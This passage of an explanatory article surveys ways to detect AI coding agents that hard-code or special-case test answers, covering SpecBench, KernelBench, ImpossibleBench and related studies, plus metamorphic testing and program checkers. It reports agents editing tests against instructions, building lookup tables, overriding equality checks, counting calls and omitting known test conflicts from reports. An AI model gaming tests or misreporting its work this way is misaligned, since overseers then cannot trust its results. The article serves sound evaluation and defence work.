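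Not all of these failures come from the patch-writing model, because a language model also wrote the visible test, which may not match the bug report. When the researchers revealed the benchmark's own tests for the bug and held back only the tests that check whether anything else broke, the failure rates were 5.8% and 11.3%. Both models are well out of date, so the figures are better evidence that the problem continued after the move to language models than of how common it is today.

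### SpecBench and the lookup-table compiler

The tasks in these studies are small, or change only a small part of a program. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure the same effect when an agent writes a whole system. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features as a real user would, using only combinations that the specification requires. The reference solution passes both sets of tests.

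The benchmark's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, which the researchers call the reward hacking gap. They ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source agent paired with several other models) about 2,000 times in all. Nearly every visible score was close to 100%, while held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

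Larger systems had larger gaps. The reported growth for every tenfold increase in code size is 28 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 27 in the body, where the figure applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The difference is clearer at the extremes, where the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

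One of the largest gaps came from the C compiler task, where Codex's program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The visible tests checked whether compiled programs produced the right output. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, which was already installed on the machine, and saved what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line hash table that matched each test program to its saved output. Given a program, the supposed compiler hashed the text, looked up the result, and produced code that printed it.

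The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The agent was working inside AIDE, a search procedure that keeps a tree of candidate programs and picks between them by visible score. AIDE therefore chose the table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Picking by held-out score would have selected the compiler, but AIDE did not have those scores.

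The table is also much easier to improve than the real compiler. To pass another test, the compiler may need a whole new language feature that works with all the others, while the table needs only one more entry, with the answer taken from GCC. Any search that selects on visible score alone will therefore tend to favour the table, whether or not the model is prone to cheating. Testing with a single held-out program would have exposed the table.

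Deliberate exploits like this were rare, though. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones. It had separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. The agent had not hard-coded any answers; it had just never had a test that used both features at once.

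Adding such tests to the visible set cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed it on several others. The researchers suggest that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but had no indication that it should, and may widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

Another example is a compiler from outside the benchmark, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 186,000 lines of Rust under human supervision. It passes a well-known suite of over 900 C programs. On the benchmark's compiler task, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests, nearly all because it accepted invalid C programs that it should have rejected. The suite that guided its development contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat the 14.5-point difference as reward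 hacking, but the failures seem better described as the result of an untested requirement.

The gap between visible and held-out scores is therefore a good sign that visible scores are too high, but it doesn't measure memorisation well. It can even be zero for a program that fails every test. A tester who mainly wants to find stored answers would do better to write one batch of tests, show the model a random half, and hold back the rest, so that both halves are equally hard. An honest but limited compiler would score about the same on both, while a lookup table would still fall from 97% to zero. The tester would still need harder tests to find out whether the program is correct.

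### How to build stronger held-out tests

A better suite includes inputs on which plausible wrong programs fail. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks the whole path from each node separately. This is fast enough to pass on random trees, because they are shallow. On a tree that is one long chain, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes and the program runs out of time, but a random generator will almost never produce such a tree.

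Their method asks a language model for several kinds of input:

- ten small inputs that the model writes directly, modelled on the examples in the problem statement
- larger random inputs, from a generator program that the model writes
- for problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", a separate generator for each answer in place of the general one, so that a program can't pass by always giving the common one
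- "hacking" inputs, for which the model first describes some tempting but flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and writes generators for those situations

Another program, also written by the model, removes inputs that break the problem's rules. The expected answers come from up to eight human-written solutions. The method looks for two solutions that agree on more than 90% of the inputs and keeps only the cases where they agree. With GPT-4o, this cost about $0.23 per problem. He and colleagues used the method to build HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems.

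HardTests evaluates its tests by precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. For programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its tests averaged 79% precision, compared with 61% for the older collection TACO and 52% for CodeContests. Recall was 92%. On the hardest problems, precision was 56%, compared with 18% for TACO and 11% for CodeContests, so 44% of the programs HardTests accepted were still wrong. Precision depends partly on who wrote the programs, since a weak model produces few correct ones. For GPT-4o's programs, average precision was 93%. For human submissions, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO, at 79% against 81%, but rejected far fewer correct programs.

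The tests from He and colleagues are designed without access to the program, so they have to cover mistakes it might contain. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reads the program and looks for a witness test against it. The system first tries to get illegal inputs past its own rule checker and wrong answers past its own answer checker, and repairs either checker if it fails.

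On 1,000 problems with ordinary checkers, the tests in HardTests rejected 79.3% of wrong programs, while the suite that Shi and colleagues built rejected 96.3%. The newer suite accepted slightly fewer correct programs, 95.9% compared with 98.3%. The comparison probably overstates the newer suite's advantage, because the researchers aimed its tests at wrong programs from the same collection. Writing inputs that make wrong programs fail also takes skill. The best model they tried, DeepSeek V3.2, succeeded on 65% of the programs it targeted, but only 24% with its reasoning mode turned off.

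Choosing tests by reading the program loses some of the protection against disguised code. An agent that recognised the Fermat loop in Program D would know to try 341, but it might recognise nothing in deliberately tangled code. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving coding agents only the problem statement and one reference solution, not the programs under test. Each agent wrote up to 50 inputs per problem.

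The researchers ran these inputs on 20,375 human submissions that had passed the official hidden tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. One agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, found 589 wrong programs, and five agents together found 906, or 4.4% of the submissions. So even test suites that experts write for competitions let through a noticeable number of wrong programs. The official tests still caught slightly more of the programs already known to be faulty, 93.6% compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents. The same number of random inputs caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests.

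In a separate comparison, the first random input was about twice as effective as the first agent-written one, since it exposes programs that fail on nearly every input. Later random inputs mostly caught the same programs again, and each further agent-written input added nearly six times as much as a further random one. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a similar problem in CodeContests+, a large training collection whose tests are often so alike that extra ones add little.

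Aggressive test generation also produces many bad tests. Xie and colleagues kept 906 suspect submissions and discarded 1,094 because every input that had broken them was illegal. They also withdrew 125 of Codex's findings when a larger vote among accepted programs showed that the expected answer was probably wrong. All but two of those findings came from a single problem.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off. For one problem, new tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the pass rate of supposedly correct programs also fell, from 100% to 80.5%. That second drop may be partly justified, because inspection suggested that the original tests had missed many subtleties. On other problems the new tests were faulty, either because they were so slow that most correct programs ran out of time or because they used inputs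 outside the specification.

Generated tests for changes to real software can wrongly require details of the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers manually inspected the new suites, found 53 that required behaviour specific to the official fix, and corrected them before reporting results. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring generated tests on whether they accept correct patches as well as whether they reject incorrect ones. It uses 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and finds that tests can reject incorrect patches and still be unreliable.

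### Honest mistakes and leaked tests

Most programs that fail a held-out test may well have ordinary bugs rather than hard-coded answers. Suppose 2% of submitted programs are hard-coded and all of these fail, while 10% of the rest fail because of ordinary bugs. Then only about one failing program in six is hard-coded. Ordinary bugs do seem to be the more common cause of failure. SWE-ABS examined 100 agent-written patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, often with a missing edge case.

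The size of the drop in pass rate from visible to held-out tests helps a little. A program that passes every visible test and almost no held-out ones is very likely a lookup table, since an honest bug that broad would usually fail some visible tests too. Hybrid solutions, which combine special-casing with an honest heuristic, are harder to identify. Removing Program D's first two lines changes its output only for the input 1000, so no held-out test can distinguish the special-cased program from the honest heuristic. This may partly explain why Gabor and colleagues found held-out tests less useful than an LLM judge for detecting reward hacking.

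Leaks are more serious because they remove the guarantee altogether, and Gui found that agents do look for hidden tests. Xie and colleagues kept the official tests outside the agents' working folders, then searched the records of 529 runs and found no sign that the agents had accessed them. For a second experiment, they used only contest problems published after the model's training data ended, in case it had memorised older ones.

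Held-out tests can also leak gradually. The students in Smith and colleagues' dataset never saw the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many they had passed and could revise and resubmit. Their final programs overfitted too, and the repair tools did no worse than the students. A developer who keeps choosing the version with the best held-out score is doing much the same thing, and after enough rounds that score will also be too high.

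The safest approach is to generate the tests at random after the program is finished, so that no one can find them beforehand. The tester then needs a reference solution to supply the answers, and must make sure the program can't access it. If Codex's supposed compiler had called GCC while it ran, instead of storing GCC's results in advance, it could also have passed most of the held-out tests, provided GCC was installed where the tests ran.

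## What does changing the tests slightly reveal?

Held-out tests can show that Program D is wrong, but not that it contains a stored answer. A tester who knows the visible tests can look for a stored answer directly through input perturbation, which means slightly changing the input from a visible test and comparing the program's answers to the original and changed inputs.

Program D returns 171 for n = 999, 168 for n = 1000 and 171 for n = 1001. The correct answer is 168 for all three, because neither 1000 nor 1001 (7 × 11 × 13) is prime. The program is therefore right only at 1000, the tested input. Without its first two lines, it would return 171 all three times, as an ordinary bug would be expected to cause. A faulty algorithm usually makes similar errors on neighbouring inputs, so a single right answer at a tested input suggests special-casing.

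This pattern doesn't prove hard-coding. A bug that affects only odd numbers would also produce it, so the tester should also try 998 and 1002. Program D returns 171 for both. The check also works only where the general part of the program fails. Program D makes no mistakes around the other two visible tests, 10 and 100, so a tester who tried only numbers near those would find nothing.

### Choosing a change and finding the new answer

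The specification must allow the changed input, or a failure is not evidence of hard-coding. For prime counting, any other non-negative integer is valid, but structured inputs need more care. If the specification promises a sorted list, changing one element may put the list out of order. If the input is a tree, adding an edge creates a loop, but moving a leaf to another branch gives a valid tree. If a file begins with the number of lines that follow, a tester who deletes a line must also change that number.

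Each changed test also needs a new expected answer, which usually comes from a reference solution but can sometimes be worked out from a trusted old answer. For example, there are 168 primes up to 1000. Since neither 1000 nor 1001 is prime, the answers for 999 and 1001 are also 168. General rules that relate answers in this way are called metamorphic relations, and they can replace the reference solution on some tasks.

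The size of the change also matters. Changing 1000 slightly doesn't expose the version of Program B that returns 168 whenever n is above 900. The nearest input with a different right answer is 996, where the count is 167 but this program still returns 168. It therefore makes sense to include at least one change that alters the right answer, since a stored answer may otherwise stay right by luck.

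### Clean software and car emissions

Researchers formalized this idea after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's diesel software limited nitrogen oxide emissions when it detected the conditions of the official laboratory test, and let the car pollute heavily the rest of the time. In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) call this software doping and define what makes a program "clean", or free of doping.

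Their simplest definition covers settings that shouldn't affect a program's output. A printer is clean if it prints any standard document identically with every compatible cartridge, so a printer that rejects rival brands is doped. But this definition doesn't limit what a program does outside a chosen set of standard inputs, so an emissions controller that works properly in the laboratory test and badly everywhere else would count as clean.

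A stronger definition compares standard inputs with their neighbours. It uses a distance between inputs, dᵢ, a distance between outputs, dₒ, and two tolerances, κᵢ and κₒ. A program S that always gives the same output for the same input is robustly clean if, for every standard input x and every input x′:

if dᵢ(x, x′) ≤ κᵢ, then dₒ(S(x), S(x′)) ≤ κₒ

If an input is close to a standard input, its output must be close to the standard input's output. If the program's output can vary from run to run, each possible output for one input must be close to some possible output for the other.

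D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy controller. It reads the throttle position t, which runs from 0 to 2, and injects a dose of fluid that reduces emissions to t³ / (2 × dose). The laboratory test covers only values of t up to 1. An honest controller always injects a dose of t², so its emissions are t/2. The doped controller injects t² within the test range but only t above it, where its emissions are t²/2.

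With κᵢ = 2 and κₒ = 1, the honest controller is robustly clean because its emissions always stay between 0 and 1. The doped controller emits 0.5 at the top of the test range and 2 at full throttle. This difference of 1.5 exceeds κₒ, so the doped controller is not robustly clean.

Whether slightly changed tests expose the doped controller depends largely on the tolerances. Both dosing rules give the same emissions at t = 1 and diverge gradually above it. With κₒ = 1, the doped controller breaks the bound only when t exceeds √2, or about 1.41, so testing just beyond the test range would not catch it. A third definition replaces the two tolerances with a function f and requires dₒ(S(x), S(x′)) ≤ f(dᵢ(x, x′)). If f(d) = d/2, the honest controller still passes, but the doped one fails as soon as t exceeds 1. Moving t from 1 to 1.1, for example, changes its emissions by 0.105, and the limit is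 0.05.

These definitions compare a program with itself, so they don't require a reference solution. They also don't require access to the source code. Barthe (2018) points out in *Facets of Software Doping* that this is useful for cars and printers, whose owners usually have no control over the software inside.

However, a clean program can still be wrong. For prime counting, a natural bound is f(d) = d, because changing n by one changes the count by at most one. Program D breaks this bound between 999 and 1000, where its output changes by 3. Without its first two lines, it satisfies the bound everywhere but is wrong for every n above 340.

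A program that isn't clean may also be the result of an honest mistake. D'Argenio and colleagues mention an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. They leave intent out of their formal definitions.

### Renaming Quake III

Sometimes the best change to a test is one that should have no effect. In 2001, the graphics-card maker ATI released a driver (the software that connects a card to the rest of the computer) that detected when the game Quake III Arena was running and lowered its texture quality to raise the frame rate. According to The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001), ATI told nobody about this until critics challenged it.

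Neowin's *ati drivers geared for quake 3* describes how the hardware site HardOCP exposed a hidden optimisation for Quake 3 in ATI's driver. A small tool changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack", and the renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same machine with the same driver. Weinand reports in *RADEON 8500* that ATI removed the optimisation after harsh criticism.

HardOCP did not need to know the right frame rate, because a game's name shouldn't affect its speed. Changing an incidental detail also works on a program that uses that detail to recognise a test. The GPT-4.1 program that looked for the name `other_method` would fail if a tester renamed the method. Moving the test file would expose a program that looks up its answers there.

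### Constant outputs in GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs a computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Kernel benchmarks measure speed, but only for kernels whose outputs match those of a reference program to within a small tolerance. Each test may use new random numbers, but if these all come from a narrow range, a kernel can exploit what they have in common.

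*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. One problem asked for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if its dimensions matched those in the test. The kernel passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

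A constant output can pass in much the same way. Suppose a kernel has to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues' tolerance would allow an error of about 0.0015. A kernel that returned 0.5 whatever its input would pass practically every time, however many such tests the tester ran. Multiplying the inputs by 3 would expose it, because the right answer would then be about 1.5.

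Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions, with the numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs exposed the most failures. To keep the inputs valid, the researchers leave whole numbers and zeros unchanged, which preserves patterns such as triangular matrices. They also run the reference program on every version first, and discarded only two of 1,000 because the reference failed.

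The modified tests change the input values but deliberately keep the dimensions the same, because tuning a kernel for particular dimensions is a common and legitimate optimisation. Changing the dimensions would also have hidden the ReLU shortcut, because the kernel contained correct code for every other size. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a broader check that varies both dimensions and values and uses 16 random seeds. It can catch kernels that work only at the benchmark's own sizes, which changing the values alone would miss.

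Changing the inputs can't expose a hard-coded answer if the correct answer is the same for every input. In three KernelBench problems, the reference program always returns zero, so a kernel that does the same is correct. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems as badly designed.

The altered inputs changed the results on 14% of the problems, but some of those failures came from rounding errors, not shortcuts. The tests also missed four kernels that exploited the test inputs. The researchers found these by having two language models review the 453 kernels that still ran faster than the reference, then checking the results by hand. A model could also learn to expect these particular changes. The researchers suggest having a language model read each kernel and design inputs to break it.

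### Results for each degree of concealment

The table shows what a tester would see around n = 1000 for programs at each degree of concealment. The input 950 is a larger change.

| Program | n = 950 | n = 999 | n = 1000 (visible test) | n = 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 161 | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| B (if-statements) | 0 | 0 | 168 | 0 |
| B with "above 900, return 168" | 168 | 168 | 168 | 168 |
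| Fitted quadratic formula | 163 | 167 | 168 | 168 |
| C (hashed table) | 0 | 0 | 168 | 0 |
| D (hybrid) | 164 | 171 | 168 | 171 |
| D without its first two lines | 164 | 171 | 171 | 171 |

The smallest change exposes Programs B and C, but the quadratic formula is harder to catch. It is off by only one at 999, and nothing unusual happens at the tested input, so its outputs don't suggest special-casing. Its errors get larger farther from the tested inputs, and at n = 500 it gives 103 instead of 95.

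Perturbation is most useful for hybrids like Program D, because it can locate the exception as well as the fault. It is least useful for heuristics. For example, if the largest visible test were n = 300, no change of less than 41 would expose the Fermat loop.

An author who expects the tests to be changed slightly could also store answers for nearby inputs. For prime counting, about 60 entries would cover every n within 10 of a visible test. This is much harder for larger inputs. A list of a thousand integers has 2,000 neighbours that differ by one in a single place, and two million more whose differences add up to two. A program could avoid storing them all by returning the answer for the most similar tested input. That works if small changes rarely affect the right answer, as in many yes-or-no problems, which is another reason to choose changes that do affect it.

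A hybrid can also have a wider exception. Suppose Program D subtracted 3 from its count for every n from 645 to 1104, instead of storing one answer for 1000. It would be right throughout that range, so changing n from 1000 by up to 104 would not reveal a fault. The errors from 341 to 644 and above 1104 would remain. Tests close to the visible inputs therefore can't replace random tests across the whole range.

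A sudden jump in the output is not necessarily a fault, either. A program that returns the number of days in February gives 28, 29 and 28 for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The middle value differs from its neighbours, as in Program D's 171, 168, 171, but every answer is right. For functions like this, a tester has to compare the outputs with the right answers, not just look for spikes. The definitions of clean software help little here, because the tolerances would have to be so wide that almost any program would satisfy them.

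Perturbation also depends on knowing which inputs the program's author saw. If an agent has found a hidden test and stored its answer, a tester who doesn't know about the leak has no particular reason to try variations of that input.

### Changing the expected answers

A tester can also keep the inputs the same and change an expected answer. Suppose the specification is still to count the primes up to n, but the visible test for n = 1000 now expects 169 instead of the correct 168. No correct program can pass this test, so if an agent's program passes, the agent must have fitted the program to the test or tampered with the test.

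This checks the agent rather than a finished program. The existing programs A and B would both fail the changed test, so it couldn't tell them apart. The agent has to attempt the task again with the wrong answer in the test.

*ImpossibleBench*, published in October 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, applies this idea to 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has two impossible versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer. In one contest problem, for example, it changes the expected answer to a counting question from 2, which is correct, to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the tests contradict each other.

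Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each changed test on both the official fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded it if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench changes this way because LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions.

A check like this can't detect a broken test file, because every program fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their test files were broken. Some of the changed files did not compile. An agent can hardly pass such a test without repairing the file, so the original cheating rates for SWE-bench are probably somewhat too low.

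In 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and much larger programs to work on, so the difference may not come from the type of task alone.

The researchers found four kinds of cheating:

- editing the tests, despite an instruction not to
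- special-casing the tested input
- changing how comparison works, as when GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text
- recording extra information between calls, as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and gave a different answer the second time

Unlike an ordinary special case, the last two methods can pass tests that contradict each other. Running a program twice on the same input would expose the call counter. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

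### How prompts and test access affect cheating

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the conflicting contest problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

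Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case them. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

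Results for 2026 models vary just as widely. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the impossible tasks, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of them. On EvilGenie, where most problems have an honest solution, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes cheating when no solution exists from taking a shortcut when an honest solution is available.

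*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the contest problems with newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%, always by special-casing. None of them passed a conflicting test. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the basic prompt. Adding "This session is recorded." reduced that to 6, and adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." reduced it to 1. Its success on 30 solvable tasks hardly changed.

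For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. Sonnet 5.5 had cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks, so its rate evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the prompt.

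Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also said they would accept the work when all the tests passed. A model had to choose between the two, so a high cheating rate may partly reflect which instruction it favoured. When the researchers added that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it, the agents cheated in none of the 280 runs.

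Confusion doesn't fully explain the cheating, though. In 97% of the cheating runs, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the conflict, but it explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of the final reports. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

Cheating rates on impossible tasks are most useful for comparing prompts. A developer can plant one wrong answer in a copy of a project's tests, try several prompts, and see which ones lead the agent to report the error instead of writing code to match the wrong answer.

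## Can a program be checked without knowing the right answers?

Held-out tests and changed inputs both need right answers, usually from a reference solution. New software often has no reference solution, since a developer who had one could use it instead of writing a new program. Software testers call it the oracle problem when they have no practical way to tell whether a program's output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester can easily check that the proposed route exists but would struggle to confirm that there is no shorter one.

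Chen and colleagues proposed running the program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent. For example, if every link in a network works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If a program returns 34 for one direction and 31 for the other, a tester who doesn't know the true distance can still tell that at least one answer is wrong.

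A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define it as a relation between two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. To use one, a tester follows four steps:

1. Choose a source input, such as "from x to y".
2. Transform it into a follow-up input, "from y to x".
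3. Run the program on both.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

A violation proves that the program has a fault, but a program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues took their source inputs from tests that the program had already passed, which testers normally set aside. One of their examples is a program that searches a sorted list but skips an element each time it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. Searching for the neighbouring values, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program reports both as missing. The method was meant for accidental bugs, but starting from passed tests is also suited to detecting hard-coded answers, because those answers are stored for the inputs in those tests.

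### Relations for prime counting

The bound for clean software already gives one relation, that the count changes by at most one when n does. The count also never falls, because moving from n to n + 1 can't remove a prime. Together:

count(n) ≤ count(n + 1) ≤ count(n) + 1

Program B returns 0, 4 and 0 for n = 9, 10 and 11, so it rises too fast on the first step and falls on the second. The same happens around 100 and 1,000. On every other step it returns 0 twice, which satisfies both relations. If a tester picks a starting point at random from 1 to 1,000, checking a single step catches Program B only 0.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a random test with a known answer.

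For Program D, only the steps into and out of 1000 break the rule. Comparing inputs that are further apart helps a little, because the count can rise by at most b − a between inputs a and b. But a pair breaks this limit only if one input is 1000 and the other is between 983 and 1002.

The tester should therefore use the visible tests as source inputs. With 1000 as the source input, one follow-up at 1001 exposes Programs B, C and D. This is input perturbation that doesn't require the right answers. It doesn't catch Program D without its first two lines, because that version never breaks either relation.

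Other relations catch different programs. Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in 1852 that for every whole number n ≥ 1, at least one prime is greater than n and at most 2n, so count(2n) must be greater than count(n). If a and b are whole numbers greater than 1, their product is not prime, so count(ab) must equal count(ab − 1). The table lists the inputs at which each program breaks each relation.

| Program | Rises by 0 or 1 from n to n + 1 | count(2n) > count(n) | count(ab) = count(ab − 1) |
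|---|---|---|---|
| A (sieve) | none | none | none |
| B and C (stored answers only) | n = 9, 10, 99, 100, 999, 1000 | every n except 5, 50 and 500 | ab = 10, 100, 1000, 1001 |
| Fitted quadratic formula | first at n = 1700 | first at n = 2 | first at ab = 6 |
| D (hybrid) | n = 999, 1000 | none | ab = 341, 561, 645, 1000, 1001, 1105 and others |
| D without its first two lines | none | none | ab = 341, 561, 645, 1105 and others |

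Doubling n is a far better test for Programs B and C than adding one, because it requires the output to change. Only the product relation catches the Fermat loop in Program D. Below a million, only about one composite number in 3,800 exposes the loop, even though the loop's count is wrong for more than 99.9% of inputs in that range.

The sampling bound for held-out tests still applies, but e is now the share of source inputs that break the relation. That share can be thousands of times smaller than the share of wrong answers.

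### Property-based testing

A property-based testing tool generates the inputs automatically. The tester writes a rule that the program must obey, and the tool tries to find an input that breaks it. The rule may concern a single output (a sorted list must be in order) or several, as in a metamorphic relation. With Hypothesis, a widely used tool for Python, the rule about single steps looks like this:

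```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=2000))
def test_single_step(n):
    before = count_primes(n)
    after = count_primes(n + 1)
    assert before <= after <= before + 1
```

When the tool finds a failure, it looks for a simpler input that also fails. For Program D, it would report 999 or 1000, so the tester could quickly find the stored answer.

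The main advantage of metamorphic testing is scale. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can determine whether any number of generated tests pass, potentially millions, and lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the method.

But the tool still has to find a revealing input. If it drew 100 values of n uniformly at random from the range above, it would catch Program B about 26% of the time and Program D about 10% of the time. Adding the visible tests to the generated inputs would catch both programs every time. If the tester doesn't have those tests, the tool could collect the constants in the source code and try them as inputs, which would catch Program D but not Program C.

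### Program checkers

For most tasks, nobody can quantify how much a tester should trust a program that satisfies a relation thousands of times. For some mathematical functions, though, computer scientists have proved how reliable such checks are.

Manuel Blum introduced the idea of a program checker and developed it with Sampath Kannan. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) is the journal version of a 1989 paper. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's definition, in which a checker receives a program P, one input I and a confidence parameter k, and may run P on any inputs.

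- If P is right on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on I, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

Under the definition, a checker may accept or reject a program P that is right on the input I but wrong on other inputs. A lookup table of the visible tests is right on those tests but wrong elsewhere, so a checker doesn't have to reject it when I is one of them.

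A checker could meet both conditions by running a correct program and comparing its output with P's. Blum ruled this out by requiring the checker, not counting its runs of P, to take much less time than solving the problem.

Kompella and Adleman built a checker for modular exponentiation, which means computing the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. RSA encryption depends on this operation. The checker uses the rule that aᵇ times aᶠ equals aᵇ⁺ᶠ. It picks a random exponent f, runs the program P on the exponents b, f and b + f, and checks whether the answers obey the rule.

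Suppose P is wrong on b but right on at least five-sixths of the exponents in the relevant range. Then it is probably right on both f and b + f, in which case its wrong answer for b breaks the rule. This simple version assumes that m is prime. The checker has to confirm the five-sixths figure before relying on it. It starts with very small exponents, for which it can calculate the answers itself, and works up to larger ones using P's own answers.

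The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of b. The fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew for computing the power needs a number of multiplications that grows with the single logarithm. If b is about 2²⁰⁴⁸, the double logarithm in base 2 is 11 and the single logarithm is 2,048. The actual numbers of runs and multiplications are multiples of these figures.

### The linearity test

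Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed self-testing, which estimates how often a program is wrong across all its inputs by comparing its outputs with each other. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) sets out their results. A self-tester has two error limits, ε₁ and ε₂, and an allowed failure probability β. It must pass any program wrong on at most a share ε₁ of inputs and fail any program wrong on at least a share ε₂, each with probability at least 1 − β. It may pass or fail a program whose error rate is between the limits.

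The method works for functions that are linear, which here means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Taking remainders is an example. Dividing 10 and 15 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 1, and dividing their sum, 25, leaves 4. (If the remainders add up to 7 or more, the tester subtracts 7.) The linearity test picks x₁ and x₂ at random and checks whether

P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂)

A program that always returns 0 passes this test every time, since 0 + 0 = 0, and a lookup table that returns 0 for unknown inputs passes almost every time. The self-tester therefore adds a neighbour test. For remainders, this checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 at a random z. The table fails because it returns 0 for both z and z + 1.

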